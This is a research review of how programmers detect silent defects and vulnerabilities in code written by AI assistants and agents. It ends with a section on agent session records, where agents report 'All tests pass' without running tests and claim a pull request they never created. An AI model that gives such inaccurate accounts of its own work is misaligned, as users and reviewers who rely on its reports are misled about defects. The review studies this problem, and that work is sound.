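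Participants had to use the agent and could not finish a task until the code passed the pre-merge checks, which were automatic tests like those developers run before adding code to a project. Participants could not see the contents of these tests. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions and did not guarantee that the code met every requirement.

Each person did two rounds of three tasks. In each round, the agent's first version of the code was correct in one task, had a silent defect in another and failed visibly in the third. Four of the six tasks began with faulty code, a much higher share than in everyday work. The visible failures were crude, such as returning an empty result, and a comment beside the failed checks described the problem.

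The researchers counterbalanced the order of the two task sets and of the three kinds of code (correct, silently defective and visibly failing). Each participant received the three kinds in the same order in both rounds. Between the rounds, participants saw the results for their first three solutions.

| Task | Silent defect | Test that exposes it | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping class times in each room | Also merges back-to-back classes | One class ends exactly when the next begins | 1 of 12 |
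| List who attended each class | Drops people from their second class | One person attends two classes | 3 of 12 |
| Report each machine's current status | Keeps the first reading listed, not the latest | A machine's readings are out of order | 4 of 12 |
| Put waiting-list requests in order | Keeps a person's first listed request, not their earliest | An earlier request appears later in the list | 5 of 11 |
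| Merge class tags that differ only in capital letters | Separates them again while sorting | "HIIT" and "hiit" both appear | 6 of 12 |
| Add up each member's charges | Ignores refunds | A charge and an equal refund | 9 of 12 |

The success rate ranged from 8% for class times to 75% for billing. Even with only 12 people per task, chance is unlikely to explain a gap this wide. The 95% confidence intervals are about 0% to 38% for class times and 43% to 95% for billing. The overall rate of 39% therefore depends heavily on which defects the team chose. People would have looked like good checkers if all six defects had been like the ignored refund. The team's pilot had not revealed how much the tasks differed.

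Real software has similar defects. In *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?*, Patel, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 212 changes to open-source programs that each introduced a defect, which developers fixed a median of 88 days later. In 129 cases, the test for the defect failed because the program gave a wrong result, not because it crashed. The researchers gave the original tasks to agents running on eleven models. The agents completed an average of 60.7% of the tasks, but only 14.8% without introducing the later defect.

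The agents resolved the defect in an average of 91.2% of cases when the researchers told them about it. A user who can say what is wrong can therefore usually get it fixed. These figures do not measure how often agents leave silent defects in ordinary work, because Patel and colleagues selected tasks in which a developer had already made a mistake.

### Which tests reveal the ignored refund

In the billing task, the program had to calculate a total for each member of what seems to be a gym or similar club. It should add approved charges, subtract refunds and ignore cancelled charges. The faulty version treated refunds like cancellations and ignored them too. If a member's approved charges come to A and their refunds to R, then

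$$\text{correct total} = A - R, \qquad \text{faulty total} = A.$$

The two totals differ by R, so a test can reveal the defect only if it includes a refund. The amounts below are invented.

| Test for one member | Correct total | Faulty total | Can it reveal the defect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge of $40 | $40 | $40 | No |
| Charge of $40, cancelled charge of $15 | $40 | $40 | No |
| Charge of $40, refund of $10 | $30 | $40 | Yes |
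| Charge of $40, refund of $40 | $0 | $40 | Yes |

*FLIMs* (2025), a paper on locating faults in programs, describes four conditions that a test must meet to detect a fault. The test must run the faulty code, the code must produce a wrong value, that value must affect the output, and the person or program judging the output must notice the error. Testing with the cancelled charge is sensible but can miss the fault. The test may run the lines that mishandle refunds, but ignoring a cancelled charge is correct, so the code produces no wrong value.

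Both refund tests produce a wrong total, but the user still has to recognise that it's wrong. This is easier with the equal refund, because the balance should obviously be zero. With a $10 refund, someone who doesn't work out the right total could accept $40 as correct.

Rerunning the example in the task description, or asking the agent to check its code, might not reveal the defect. Some participants delegated more of the checking to the agent. One had it write tests and then ran them, which would reveal the defect only if the tests included a refund and expected the right total.

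*On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, 2026) found that when a language model writes tests after faulty code, the tests often repeat the fault, so the code passes. In *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026), only about 3% of the tests that models wrote from buggy code failed on that code and passed on the corrected version. A user would do better to work out the expected result from the requirements before looking at what the code returns.

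### Where checking broke down

Dissanayake and colleagues reconstructed each of the 71 silent-defect cases from participants' messages, tests, edits and recordings. They counted how many cases reached each stage between starting to check and fixing the defect.

| Stage | All cases (71) | Round 1 (36) | Round 2 (35) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the pre-merge checks | 65 | 33 | 32 |
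| Checked something relevant to the requirements | 40 | 18 | 22 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 | 15 | 20 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 | 11 | 19 |
| Fixed it after these stages | 26 | 9 | 17 |
| Fixed it by any route | 28 | 10 | 18 |

Two of the 28 fixes came by other routes, at least one of them from reading the code directly. The remaining 43 cases ended with the defect still in place:

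- In 6 cases, the participant relied on the pre-merge checks alone.
- In 23, the extra checking was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example.
- In 5, the participant tested a plausible risk that had nothing to do with the defect.
- In 5, evidence of the defect was available but the participant did not recognise what it meant.
- In 4, the participant recognised the defect but did not manage to fix it.

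More than half of the misses therefore came from generic checking. These participants made an effort, but their checks were unlikely to produce the evidence they needed. One person who relied on the supplied tests recalled that "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct". Another participant noticed that the supplied example did not test whether the program ignored capital letters, tested this separately and found the defect.

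Classifying checks as generic or relevant is partly a matter of judgement. One researcher classified all the participants' messages and test code, and a second independently classified about a quarter of them. They agreed 75% of the time. The number of defects participants fixed does not depend on this classification.

People also made less effort because the stakes were low. One participant said the tasks "felt low stakes" and that they would have checked a more serious task more. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that future tools could show what a passing check establishes and highlight untested requirements. This would address the most common reason for a miss, but they have not tested this idea.

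### Confidence, time and programming skill

After each task, participants rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that their final code met all the requirements. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed the defect (79%), they chose 4 or 5. Average confidence was 4.12 for missed defects and 4.30 for fixed ones in the first round, and 3.94 and 4.22 in the second. The ratings were too close for a manager to use them to decide which programs needed another look.

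Ratings of thoroughness were somewhat more informative. Participants rated their own checking 4.14 out of 5 on average when they fixed the defect and 3.49 when they missed it. The sixteen people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves an average of 0.93 points more thorough on the task where they succeeded. The ratings were less useful for comparing people, because someone who usually gave high ratings did not necessarily check more. Participants also gave the ratings after the task, so finding a defect could itself have made them feel thorough.

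Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into repairing and retesting the code, so the difference overstates how much longer they searched. Time mattered less than knowing what to look for. Participants averaged 8.7 minutes on the class-times task, where only one person fixed the defect, and 6.1 minutes on the billing task, where most did.

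In another experiment with planted errors, Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026, *To Tab or Not to Tab*) gave 55 programming students a tool that suggested one line of code at a time and was designed to occasionally suggest a wrong one. Students who looked at suggestions for longer accepted somewhat fewer of the wrong ones, but the correlation was weak (−0.26). Students who pressed Tab to accept suggestions more often also accepted more of the wrong ones. That correlation was much stronger (0.73), but partly automatic, since someone who accepts nearly everything will also accept the errors.

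Programming skill seems to have helped. Beginners fixed 16.7% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. The trend was statistically significant, though there were few beginners or advanced programmers, and participants rated their own skill. Experience with AI agents had no detectable relationship with success.

Less experienced participants were not correspondingly less confident. One participant understood what the program should produce but not all of the code, so they accepted the code and ran the tests. If a user doesn't know enough to write a program, an agent can still write it, but the user will have trouble checking it.

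### Improvement after feedback

Participants fixed 27.8% of silent defects in the first round and 51.4% in the second, after seeing how their first-round solutions had done. The two sets of tasks were about equally difficult, with 14 fixes each, and their order varied between participants, so easier tasks are unlikely to explain the rise.

Participants were no more likely to do extra checking in the second round, but more of them tested something relevant, and they were better at interpreting what they found. They recognised the defect in 19 of the 20 cases where they had evidence of it, compared with 11 of 15 in the first round.

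The increases in recognition and fixing were statistically significant after accounting for differences between tasks. Relevant checking rose by 13 percentage points and exposing evidence by 15, but these increases could more easily be due to chance. It is therefore unclear whether people mainly learned to choose better tests or to read the results more carefully.

The experiment also cannot separate the effects of feedback and practice, because every participant received feedback. By the second round, people knew the interface and had seen the kinds of mistakes the agent made. Two of the silent defects were nearly the same. Both kept the first entry in a list instead of comparing times, so learning about one could have helped people catch the other.

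Participants may also have guessed the experiment's purpose from the feedback. One participant, surprised to learn that one of their first three solutions had failed, suspected "a trap in the questions" and checked more thoroughly. Average confidence on silent-defect tasks fell only slightly, from 4.17 to 4.09.

### After a visible failure

Overall, participants were about as likely to fix a silent defect after the visible failure (40%) as before it (39%).

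The timing may have mattered. When the silent defect came immediately after the visible failure, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases (50%). When a task with correct code came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11 (9%). This fits the idea that a failure makes people check more carefully until the agent's next success reassures them.

The two groups together contain 13 fixes, but the overall figure of 40% implies 14. The missing fix probably belongs in the group immediately after a failure, because the paper's p-value for a simple comparison of the groups, 0.023, matches 13 fixes out of 24 in that group. The extra fix would make little difference to the result.

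A bigger problem is that the 11 cases with a correct task in between came from only six people. If one more of them had fixed both of their defects, the rate would have risen from 9% to 27%. An analysis that treated each person as a unit gave a p-value of 0.046, barely under the usual threshold of 0.05. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how hard each task was, but that adjustment doesn't rule out that these six people were weaker or less careful checkers.

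The 9% is also well below the 39% for silent defects that came before the visible failure. If the effect of a failure had just worn off, performance should have returned to roughly 39%. Seeing the agent recover could have made people too trusting, but it is at least as plausible that the group of six was unlucky or unusually weak. *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) explains that a significant result from a small study often exaggerates the true effect, because when estimates vary widely, only an unusually large difference is likely to reach significance. Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive.

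A driving experiment gives the idea some independent support. In *How Can I Trust You?* (Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek, 2025), 40 people used a simulated self-driving car while watching videos. When the car swerved strongly into the next lane, they watched the road more, but their attention to it returned to its earlier level once the car drove normally again. Their trust took longer to recover. But a swerving car is much easier to notice than a silent defect, and watching the road is only the first step toward catching an error.

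### Gaze, heart rate and typing

Participants wore smart glasses that tracked their gaze and a watch that recorded heart and breathing measures. None of these signals was reliable enough for an interface to detect when someone had stopped checking properly and prompt them.

People's gaze paused on one spot an average of 147 times a minute in tasks where they fixed the defect and 167 times a minute in tasks where they missed it. This gap probably reflected differences between people who tended to catch defects and people who did not, rather than a change in how someone looks at code when they check it well. Among the 16 people who fixed one defect and missed the other, the difference reversed, with about seven more pauses a minute in the task where they fixed the defect.

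The heart and breathing measures did not reliably differ between correct and faulty code, or between fixed and missed defects. The glasses also had a pulse sensor, but its signal was too noisy to use. Signs of physical arousal declined over the session, perhaps because people got used to the setting. The researchers averaged these measures over whole tasks, which could have hidden a brief reaction to a suspicious line. The null results therefore count against using such averages as a warning, but they do not rule out a physical reaction when people notice a problem.

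Hijazi, Durães and colleagues (2023) had better results in an earlier study, *Quality Evaluation of Modern Code Reviews Through Intelligent Biometric Program Comprehension*, where they predicted the quality of code reviews with 87.77% accuracy. But their model combined heart and pupil measures with the reviewer's expertise, the complexity of the code, the time spent and how often the reviewer returned to each part, so its accuracy does not show how well heart or pupil measures would work alone.

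In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants spent 62% of the time not typing when they fixed the defect and 43% when they missed it, which was the clearest behavioural difference between the two outcomes. They may have been reading the code or thinking about unusual cases, though some of the pauses may have been waits for the agent. Typing speed and cursor movement did not distinguish the two outcomes. A tool that measured engagement by constant activity could therefore mistake careful readers for inattentive ones.

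### Why the study has no false-alarm rate

The 72 tasks that began with correct code could have shown how often people saw a problem where there was none, but the paper does not report how often participants changed correct code unnecessarily or broke it. Without a false-alarm rate, nobody can calculate d′ or c from the results. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes both measures for studying how well people detect AI systems' errors.

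The gap matters most for interpreting the improvement in the second round. If each fix counts as a hit, and participants wrongly changed 5% of the correct programs in the first round and 15% in the second, their d′ would be about 1.1 in both rounds, and the higher hit rate would come entirely from greater suspicion. If the false-alarm rate had stayed at 5%, d′ would have risen from about 1.1 to 1.7, a real improvement in telling defective programs from correct ones.

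Suspicion helps less here than in a study where people only accept or reject an answer. Someone who distrusts every program still has to discover that refunds are missing and correct the calculation, so the 28 fixes are good evidence that people dealt with real defects. But greater suspicion could lead people to search longer and find more defects. It could also lead them to waste time and make needless edits when the code is correct, which the researchers could measure because they logged every edit and the time spent on each task.

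## Experiments on finding bugs and vulnerabilities in AI-generated code

Dissanayake and colleagues gave people faulty code from an agent and tracked what they did with it. Most other experiments with programmers cover a narrower part of the work. In writing experiments, participants write a program with or without an AI assistant, and the researchers check it for faults. In reviewing experiments, participants judge code that the researchers chose in advance.

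Writing experiments measure how well people avoid faults when they program with an assistant, which is a different ability from spotting faults in existing code. A participant who hands in a sound program may have rejected a bad suggestion or never received one, and a fault in a program may be the assistant's mistake or the participant's own. These experiments therefore rarely provide a hit rate or a false-alarm rate. Reviewing experiments can provide both, because everyone judges code whose faults the researchers already know.

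Many of the writing experiments are about vulnerabilities, which are faults that an attacker could exploit. A vulnerable program can work perfectly for ordinary users. For example, a function meant to open files only from the folder "/safedir" might check that the requested path begins with that name. The path "/safedir/../secrets" passes the check, but the two dots lead back out of the folder. Tests with ordinary file names would not reveal the problem.

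### Two early studies of secure programming

In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2022), Perry, Srivastava and colleagues gave 47 people, most of them students, five short programming tasks. They randomly assigned 33 people to work with Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, and 14 to work without it. Everyone could search the internet and had up to two hours for all five tasks.

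| Task | Secure answers with the assistant | Secure answers without it |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt text (Python) | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message (Python) | 3% | 21% |
| Open files from one folder only (Python) | 12% | 29% |
| Add a student to a database (JavaScript) | 36% | 50% |
| Write a number with commas (C) | 21% | 14% |

Across all five tasks, about 19% of answers were secure with the assistant and 31% without it. In the database task, the assistant often put the student's name directly into the database command, which would let an attacker enter a "name" that contains a command (SQL injection). Twelve of the 33 people with the assistant submitted code with this weakness, compared with one of the 14 without it.

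Perry and colleagues write in their abstract that people with the assistant wrote "significantly less secure code", but their statistical evidence is weaker than that suggests. In the analysis of all tasks together, which adjusts for experience and security training, the assistant roughly halved the odds of a secure answer, with a 95% confidence interval from a reduction of about 72% to an increase of 2% (p = 0.056). When they analysed each task separately with the same adjustments, none of the assistant's effects remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Several simpler comparisons, including the one for SQL injection, were significant, but these were not corrected for multiple tests. The comparison group had only 14 people, so each person's answer counts for about seven percentage points in that group's results.

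On every task, people with the assistant rated their answers as more secure, on average, than people without it. This consistency is the best evidence for the effect, because some of the more striking comparisons involve very few people. For example, among people who wrote insecure encryption code, the average rating was 3.5 with the assistant and 2.0 without it, but only two people without the assistant wrote such code.

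One participant's work shows how testing can give false reassurance. The assistant gave the participant insecure code for signing a message, with one line missing. The participant worked out the missing line from the error messages, wrote tests, and submitted the code once they passed. The error messages and tests concerned only whether the code worked, so neither gave a reason to question its security.

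Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022) found a much smaller effect in *Lost at C*. They asked 58 students to write a shopping-list program in C, where small mistakes with memory can cause serious vulnerabilities. The students had two weeks to complete 11 functions on their own computers, and half of them received suggestions from a smaller Codex model as they typed.

Sandoval and colleagues used a non-inferiority test to see whether they could rule out a large increase in vulnerabilities, whereas Perry and colleagues had looked for a difference between the groups. Medical researchers use such tests to check that a treatment's side effects stay within an acceptable limit. Sandoval and colleagues set the limit at a 10% increase in severe bugs per line of code. They ruled out a larger increase among functions that compiled (p = 0.04), but narrowly failed to do so among functions that also passed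 the basic tests (p = 0.06).

The 10% is the largest increase the researchers were willing to tolerate, not the increase they observed. Students with suggestions had fewer severe bugs per line on average, but slightly more per function that compiled (2.21 compared with 2.09). They also completed more functions, so their working code contained 451 severe bugs, compared with 290 in the other group. A team that uses an assistant to write more code may therefore have more bugs to find, even if the code is no worse.

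Sandoval and colleagues also traced where the bugs came from, which brings their experiment closer to a study of error catching. Students who had AI suggestions wrote about 60% of their code themselves, and that code contained 63% of the bugs, so the suggestions were about as buggy as the students' own code.

One common bug was storing a reference to an item's name instead of a copy. If the program later reused that part of memory, the name could change or disappear. Of the 29 students who received AI suggestions, 24 handed in code with this bug, and for 17 of them it first appeared in a suggestion. One student received suggestions containing the bug 69 times and accepted five. Students may have rejected suggestions without noticing the bug, since people also reject suggestions that don't fit what they're writing.

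### Why the two results differ

The tasks probably account for much of the difference. To sign a message securely, a programmer has to know which libraries and settings are safe, and an unsafe choice produces no visible symptom. If an assistant offers a working but unsafe solution, the programmer may stop searching before learning about a better one. Perry and colleagues suggest that this may have happened in the folder task, where some participants found the safe method through an internet search.

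The shopping list task required less specialist knowledge but constant care with memory. Even without the assistant's suggestions, students made about two severe bugs per function, so the assistant had less opportunity to steer them away from a safe solution they would otherwise have found. In the experiment by Perry and colleagues, people with the assistant gave a higher share of secure answers than people without it only on the one task in C.

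The two studies also differed in how the AI helped. Participants in the first study asked for code in a separate window and could copy a complete answer. Those in the second saw short completions, usually a few lines at most, inside a program they were writing. They also had more time to make corrections, with two weeks instead of two hours.

The results conflict less than the papers' conclusions do. Perry and colleagues could not quite rule out the possibility of no effect, and Sandoval and colleagues tested one program in one language. *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier 25-person experiment with a result between these two. In it, GitHub Copilot, a commercial coding assistant, improved security only on the more complex problems.

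### Professional developers and newer models

Mousavi and colleagues then ran their own experiment with 44 professional developers and a version of Copilot based on the 2024 model GPT-4o. Each developer did one Java task with Copilot and another without it. One task was to set up an encrypted connection to a server, and the other was to let an application read a user's Gmail account with the user's permission. The researchers told all the developers that their work would be judged on security as well as function.

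In the Gmail task, 20 of 22 developers produced working code with Copilot, compared with 10 of 22 without it, and the average time fell from 62 minutes to 23. But no program in either task was fully secure, with or without Copilot. In the connection task, for example, none of the 44 programs checked that the server's certificate belonged to the address being contacted, so an attacker with a valid certificate for another site could have impersonated the server.

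Few developers recognised that their code was insecure. In three of 44 cases with Copilot and eight of 44 without it, they disagreed with the statement that they had solved the task securely. This difference could easily be due to chance, so the study does not confirm that assistants make people more confident in insecure code. It also cannot show whether developers can tell secure from insecure code, because nobody wrote a fully secure program.

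Only two of the 44 developers deliberately raised security with Copilot. One asked it to act as a security expert, and the first reply still contained all three vulnerabilities found in the connection task. When the developer asked for a second check, Copilot fixed the one that looked most serious, code that accepted any certificate. The other developer asked for a security review, received several recommendations and stopped without acting on them.

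Mousavi and colleagues later added a request for a security review to the end of 38 saved conversations. Copilot then replaced insecure or unspecified encryption standards in 13 of 14 programs and added the missing address check in 42% of cases, but it did not fix most of the problems in the Gmail task. Some vulnerabilities had therefore remained even though Copilot could have removed them if asked.

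Coding agents from 2026 write whole applications, so users have much more to check. In *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings*, Andročec (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI build 400 small and medium-sized web applications. The median application took under three minutes to build, less time than most people would need to read its code.

Half of the requests included a paragraph of security requirements. These requirements reduced warnings from automatic security scanners by 35% (95% confidence interval 29% to 40%). They also roughly doubled the number of outside software packages the applications relied on, sometimes because the agent added a login system to an application that had no users. Each added package may also need checking.

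Andročec did not confirm that the warnings were real vulnerabilities. The experiment shows that newer agents respond well to security instructions, but no people reviewed these applications, so it does not show whether users would find the remaining problems. Those problems may be harder to see than the ones in earlier code. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (Gao, Tahir and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 34 practitioners and researchers who found syntax errors easy to diagnose but had more trouble with misunderstood requests, unconfirmed assumptions and forgotten special cases.

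### Judging AI-written assertions

If reading all of an agent's code takes too long, people could review a short description of what the code should do. One form is an assertion, a line of code containing a condition that should be true at that point. If the condition is false, the program stops with an error. Developers use assertions in tests, and some researchers have proposed that people check AI-written assertions instead of the full program.

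Suppose a function takes two lists, `a` and `b`, and returns the numbers they share, each once and in order. An AI system might write this assertion about the result:

```python
assert result == sorted(x for x in a if x in b)
```

The assertion looks right and works for many lists, but it can report an error in a function that works. If `a` is [1, 4, 5] and `b` is [5, 1, 7], the function returns [1, 5] and the assertion passes. If `a` is [1, 1, 2] and `b` is [1, 4], the correct result is [1], but the assertion checks for [1, 1].

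This is a simplified version of an assertion that Kaufman, Murali and colleagues used in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026). They asked 86 Python programmers, two thirds of them professional developers, to judge assertions about 26 short functions. Each function had one correct and one incorrect assertion, written by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and each programmer saw ten assertions. An assertion counted as correct if it never reported an error when the function's result was right, even if it missed some wrong results.

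The programmers accepted 73.9% of the correct assertions and rejected 49.0% of the incorrect ones. Their confidence averaged about 4 out of 5 whether or not the assertion was correct, and whether or not they had judged it correctly, so it was not useful for deciding which verdicts to recheck.

Programmers rejected 49.0% of incorrect assertions (the hit rate) and 26.1% of correct ones (the false-alarm rate). These rates give a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.62 and a response bias (c) of about 0.33. A programmer with this sensitivity who saw one correct and one incorrect assertion side by side would pick out the incorrect one about 67% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

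The positive c means that the programmers leaned toward accepting, which explains the gap between 74% and 49%. With the same sensitivity and no bias, they would have judged about 62% of each kind correctly. The low d′ is the larger problem, because no change of criterion could make them reliable.

Kaufman and colleagues suggest that people may be inclined to accept AI-written code, or that finding a logical error is harder than confirming that there isn't one. Their experiment cannot separate these explanations because it included no assertions that participants believed a person had written.

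The pooled figures also hide large differences between functions. Kaufman and colleagues give separate results for five of the 26.

| What the function does | Incorrect assertion rejected | Correct assertion rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Lists the elements that two lists share | 10% | 8% |
| Matches parentheses | 82% | 82% |
| Looks for numbers that are close together | 18% | 23% |
| Checks for whole numbers | 75% | 18% |
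| Chooses a number from a range | 60% | 39% |

For the first three functions, people could hardly tell the two assertions apart and rejected both at nearly the same rate. But they accepted nearly all assertions for the shared-elements function and rejected nearly all for the parentheses function. The single c of 0.33 averages these opposite tendencies and does not describe a general habit of accepting AI output. The researchers selected these three functions because people's accuracy on the two assertions differed most, so these are extreme cases. Only about 14 people judged each assertion, so some of the variation must be chance.

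Pooling also mixes people with different criteria, which usually makes the combined d′ lower than a typical individual's. The d′ of 0.62 is a reasonable summary of the group's verdicts, but it does not measure any one programmer's ability.

Programmers took longer on incorrect assertions when they caught the error, averaging 123 seconds on those they rejected and 97 seconds on those they accepted. They spent about the same time on correct assertions whether they accepted or rejected them. The extra time may have helped them find the error, or they may have become suspicious first and then spent time confirming the error.

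Ten other programmers talked through their reasoning on five of the functions, and their accounts fit the second explanation better. In 18 of the 29 cases where they judged an assertion incorrect, they worked through an example that would make it fail, usually after something else had made them suspicious. They did well when they could match each part of the assertion to a part of the function's description, as with the check for whole numbers. That method works poorly for the shared-elements assertion, where every part looks familiar and the fault appears only when a number occurs twice. When they relied on intuition, they were wrong in seven of 12 cases.

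#### Explanations of the assertions

The experiment's original purpose was to test whether explanations help. Some programmers saw only an assertion, while others also saw a comment in plain English. The comment could match the assertion exactly, describe a stricter or looser condition, or be stricter in some cases and looser in others. Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that comments would improve people's judgements.

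The comments made no detectable difference to accuracy overall, even when they matched the assertion exactly. People spent longer on assertions with exact comments, averaging 115 seconds compared with 94 seconds for assertions without comments. An accurate comment on a faulty assertion restates the error in plain English, so a reader still has to compare it carefully with what the function should do.

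Comments that left out part of the condition may have done harm. People who saw one judged 54.3% of assertions correctly, compared with 62.7% for people who saw no comment, and were more confident (4.25 compared with 3.99 out of 5). The test for accuracy compared incomplete comments with exact ones, rather than with no comment, and gave p = 0.037 without correction for multiple comparisons. The rise in confidence has stronger support (p = 0.005). Similarly, people shown displays of finished agent runs sometimes became surer of their verdicts without becoming demonstrably more accurate.

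The programmers were somewhat better at judging how much of a function's behaviour an assertion covered. Their ratings rose with the number of bugs the assertion could detect, but the correlation was weak (0.18). Programming experience did not detectably predict accuracy, unlike in the live coding experiment with silent defects, where more skilled programmers fixed more of the defects.

The functions were short and came from a standard test set for AI models. Newer models would probably write fewer incorrect assertions for them, but that alone would not make the remaining errors easier to spot. Kaufman and colleagues expect longer programs to make the task harder.

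### The effort of checking

Checking AI-written code takes effort that error counts don't measure. According to CHI 2026 map's review of *When Help Hurts*, an experiment published by Fan, Liu, Pan and Zhang in 2026, 60 people did three Python tasks without AI or with the same model in one of three forms. The model suggested code inside the editor, answered in a chat window, or guided people through a structured request. Because the model stayed the same, differences between the three forms came from the interface.

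AI help lowered people's workload, made them faster and improved the correctness of their code. Fan and colleagues measured the effort of checking with an index of verification load, which combined several signs of trouble, including failed runs, the time before the code first compiled, repeated rewriting, pauses and switching. The load varied with the interface and the difficulty of the task, and it statistically accounted for part of the rise in stress and fatigue from one task to the next.

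The last result is the least certain, because the researchers assigned the interfaces but not the load. Tired people may pause more and make more failed attempts, so a higher index could be a result of fatigue as well as a cause of it. The tasks were also short and mostly done in a single session, so they provide little evidence about fatigue after a full day of reviewing.

The index measures effort, not how well people catch errors, and less effort is not always better. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, people spent more of their time not typing when they fixed a silent defect than when they missed it. An interface designed to remove pauses could remove some of the time people spend thinking about what might be wrong.

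People may not notice how hard they are working. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder*, White, Rose and colleagues (2026) had 20 students read short Java programs, half of them with help from Google's chatbot Gemini. A small motor on the student's arm or shoulder vibrated every three to five seconds, and the student pressed a button in response. Slower responses indicate that the main task takes more attention.

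Students responded 11.2% more slowly with Gemini, excluding periods when they were typing, but rated their workload about the same. They were still 6.9% slower during the quiz that followed, when they could no longer use Gemini. Their quiz scores were close to the maximum with and without Gemini, so the study could not show whether the extra effort improved understanding. The students also did not have to look for bugs. Some said they had skimmed the code or read Gemini's explanation instead, which would be risky if the two disagreed.

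### Reviewing a proposed change

In many teams, programmers submit new code as a pull request, a proposed change that someone else reviews before it becomes part of the project. Coding agents now submit pull requests too. A reviewer who knows that an AI wrote the code might check it more carefully or trust it too much.

*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) describes an eye-tracking experiment on whether labelling code as AI-generated changes how people review it. Participants reviewed four Python files, averaging 77 lines each, presented as pull requests. In one condition, the researchers used a comment to attribute certain parts to CodeForgeAI, an invented AI tool, and in the other they left the same parts unlabelled. As the title indicates, participants spent more time on the labelled code but did not examine it more closely.

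The label gave reviewers the request that had supposedly produced the code as well as the name of the author, so a reviewer could spend more time comparing the code with the request without being any more suspicious of AI. Longer reading also doesn't necessarily lead to more catches, as the times in the experiment with silent defects showed.

Giving reviewers tests is a more direct way to help them, because a test shows what the code does with a particular input. In *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation*, a 2024 paper on the tool TiCoder, programmers judged AI-written code with different kinds of assistance. Those who received tests from the tool reported less mental demand and effort. The researchers suggest the tests gave people something concrete to reason about and left them fewer code suggestions to evaluate.

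The results for assertions suggest that this approach is limited because someone still has to decide whether a test's expected output is right. That is easy for a list of two numbers and harder for a general rule such as the shared-elements assertion. Tests with specific inputs and outputs may therefore be easier to review than assertions that cover every input, but they leave more cases unchecked.

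Records of real pull requests cannot yet show how well people review agents' code. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) compares how people comment on changes written by agents and by other people, but does not assess whether the reviewers found the bugs. It also counts a change without comments as unreviewed, although someone may have read the code and approved it without commenting. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) calls for controlled studies of how fatigue and excessive trust in automation affect reviewers, and of which evidence helps them. Such studies would need some pull requests with known faults and some with none, to measure both how often reviewers catch faults and how often they raise false alarms.

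## Records of agent sessions: false reports of success and plausible wrong results

While experiments show how people deal with errors that researchers have chosen, records of real sessions show which errors agents make in ordinary work and what they tell users about it. Accurate reporting matters most when people leave an agent alone and read only its final report, because a false claim there can hide a mistake that the rest of the trace would reveal.

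Much of the evidence comes from one collection of coding sessions, which Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) describe in *SWE-chat*. Developers contribute by installing a tool that records their sessions, then publishing the records with their code. By September 2026 the collection held almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 projects. Each record contains the developer's requests, the agent's messages and its tool calls, such as opening a file or running a command. The contributors are early adopters who work in public, so they may not be typical.

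### What final reports leave out

In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) used an early release of 5,851 SWE-chat sessions to compare the plan an agent stated, the log of its tool calls, and its final report. The agent writes the plan and the report, but the surrounding software records the log. A language model split each report into claims, and the researchers' software matched each claim to at most one action in the log.

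On average, the agents' reports mentioned 9.4% of the actions in the logs. To estimate how much a reader could reconstruct, the researchers gave a language model only the report and asked which actions the report implied, using six broad types such as reading, writing and running commands. The answers had an average F1 score of 0.20, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missing and extra items. These types left out details such as which file the agent had edited.

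Coverage is low mostly because the reports are much shorter than the sessions. The median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims, so a typical report could match only about 7% of the actions even if every claim was true. The researchers also compared only the last message of each session with the full log, although the user may have read earlier messages. And few users want a report to list every file the agent opened. Low coverage is not a warning sign, since reports left out only 1.6 percentage points more of the log in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code.

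Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tested whether reports drift toward the plan when the agent has departed from it. Let P, L and R be the sequences of action types in the plan, the log and the report, and let LCS be the length of the longest sequence that two of them share in the same order. Then

$$\text{divergence} = 1 - \frac{\text{LCS}(P,L)}{|P|}, \qquad \text{drift} = \frac{\text{LCS}(R,P) - \text{LCS}(R,L)}{|R|}.$$

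Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests. It reads the file and edits it twice but never runs the tests, then reports that it did all three steps. The divergence is 1/3, because one of the three planned steps never happened. The drift is also 1/3, because all three reported steps match the plan but only two match the log.

Across 2,327 sessions, the median drift was zero, so reports did not generally resemble the plan more than the log. But drift rose with divergence, with a correlation of 0.55. Part of this correlation follows from how the two measures are defined. If the agent carried out every planned step in order, whatever matches the plan also matches the log, so drift cannot be above zero. In general, drift cannot exceed the divergence multiplied by |P|/|R|, so its maximum rises with divergence even if agents always write their reports in the same way. The researchers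 adjusted for the lengths of the three sequences, but that does not remove the link. Reports may well drift toward abandoned plans, but the correlation probably exaggerates how much.

### How often final reports contain false claims

In one session, the agent reported "All tests pass" without having run a test. Its log contained twelve actions, all of them either reading files or searching for text in the test files. In another, an agent reported creating a pull request when it had only looked at a run of automatic checks and read some files.

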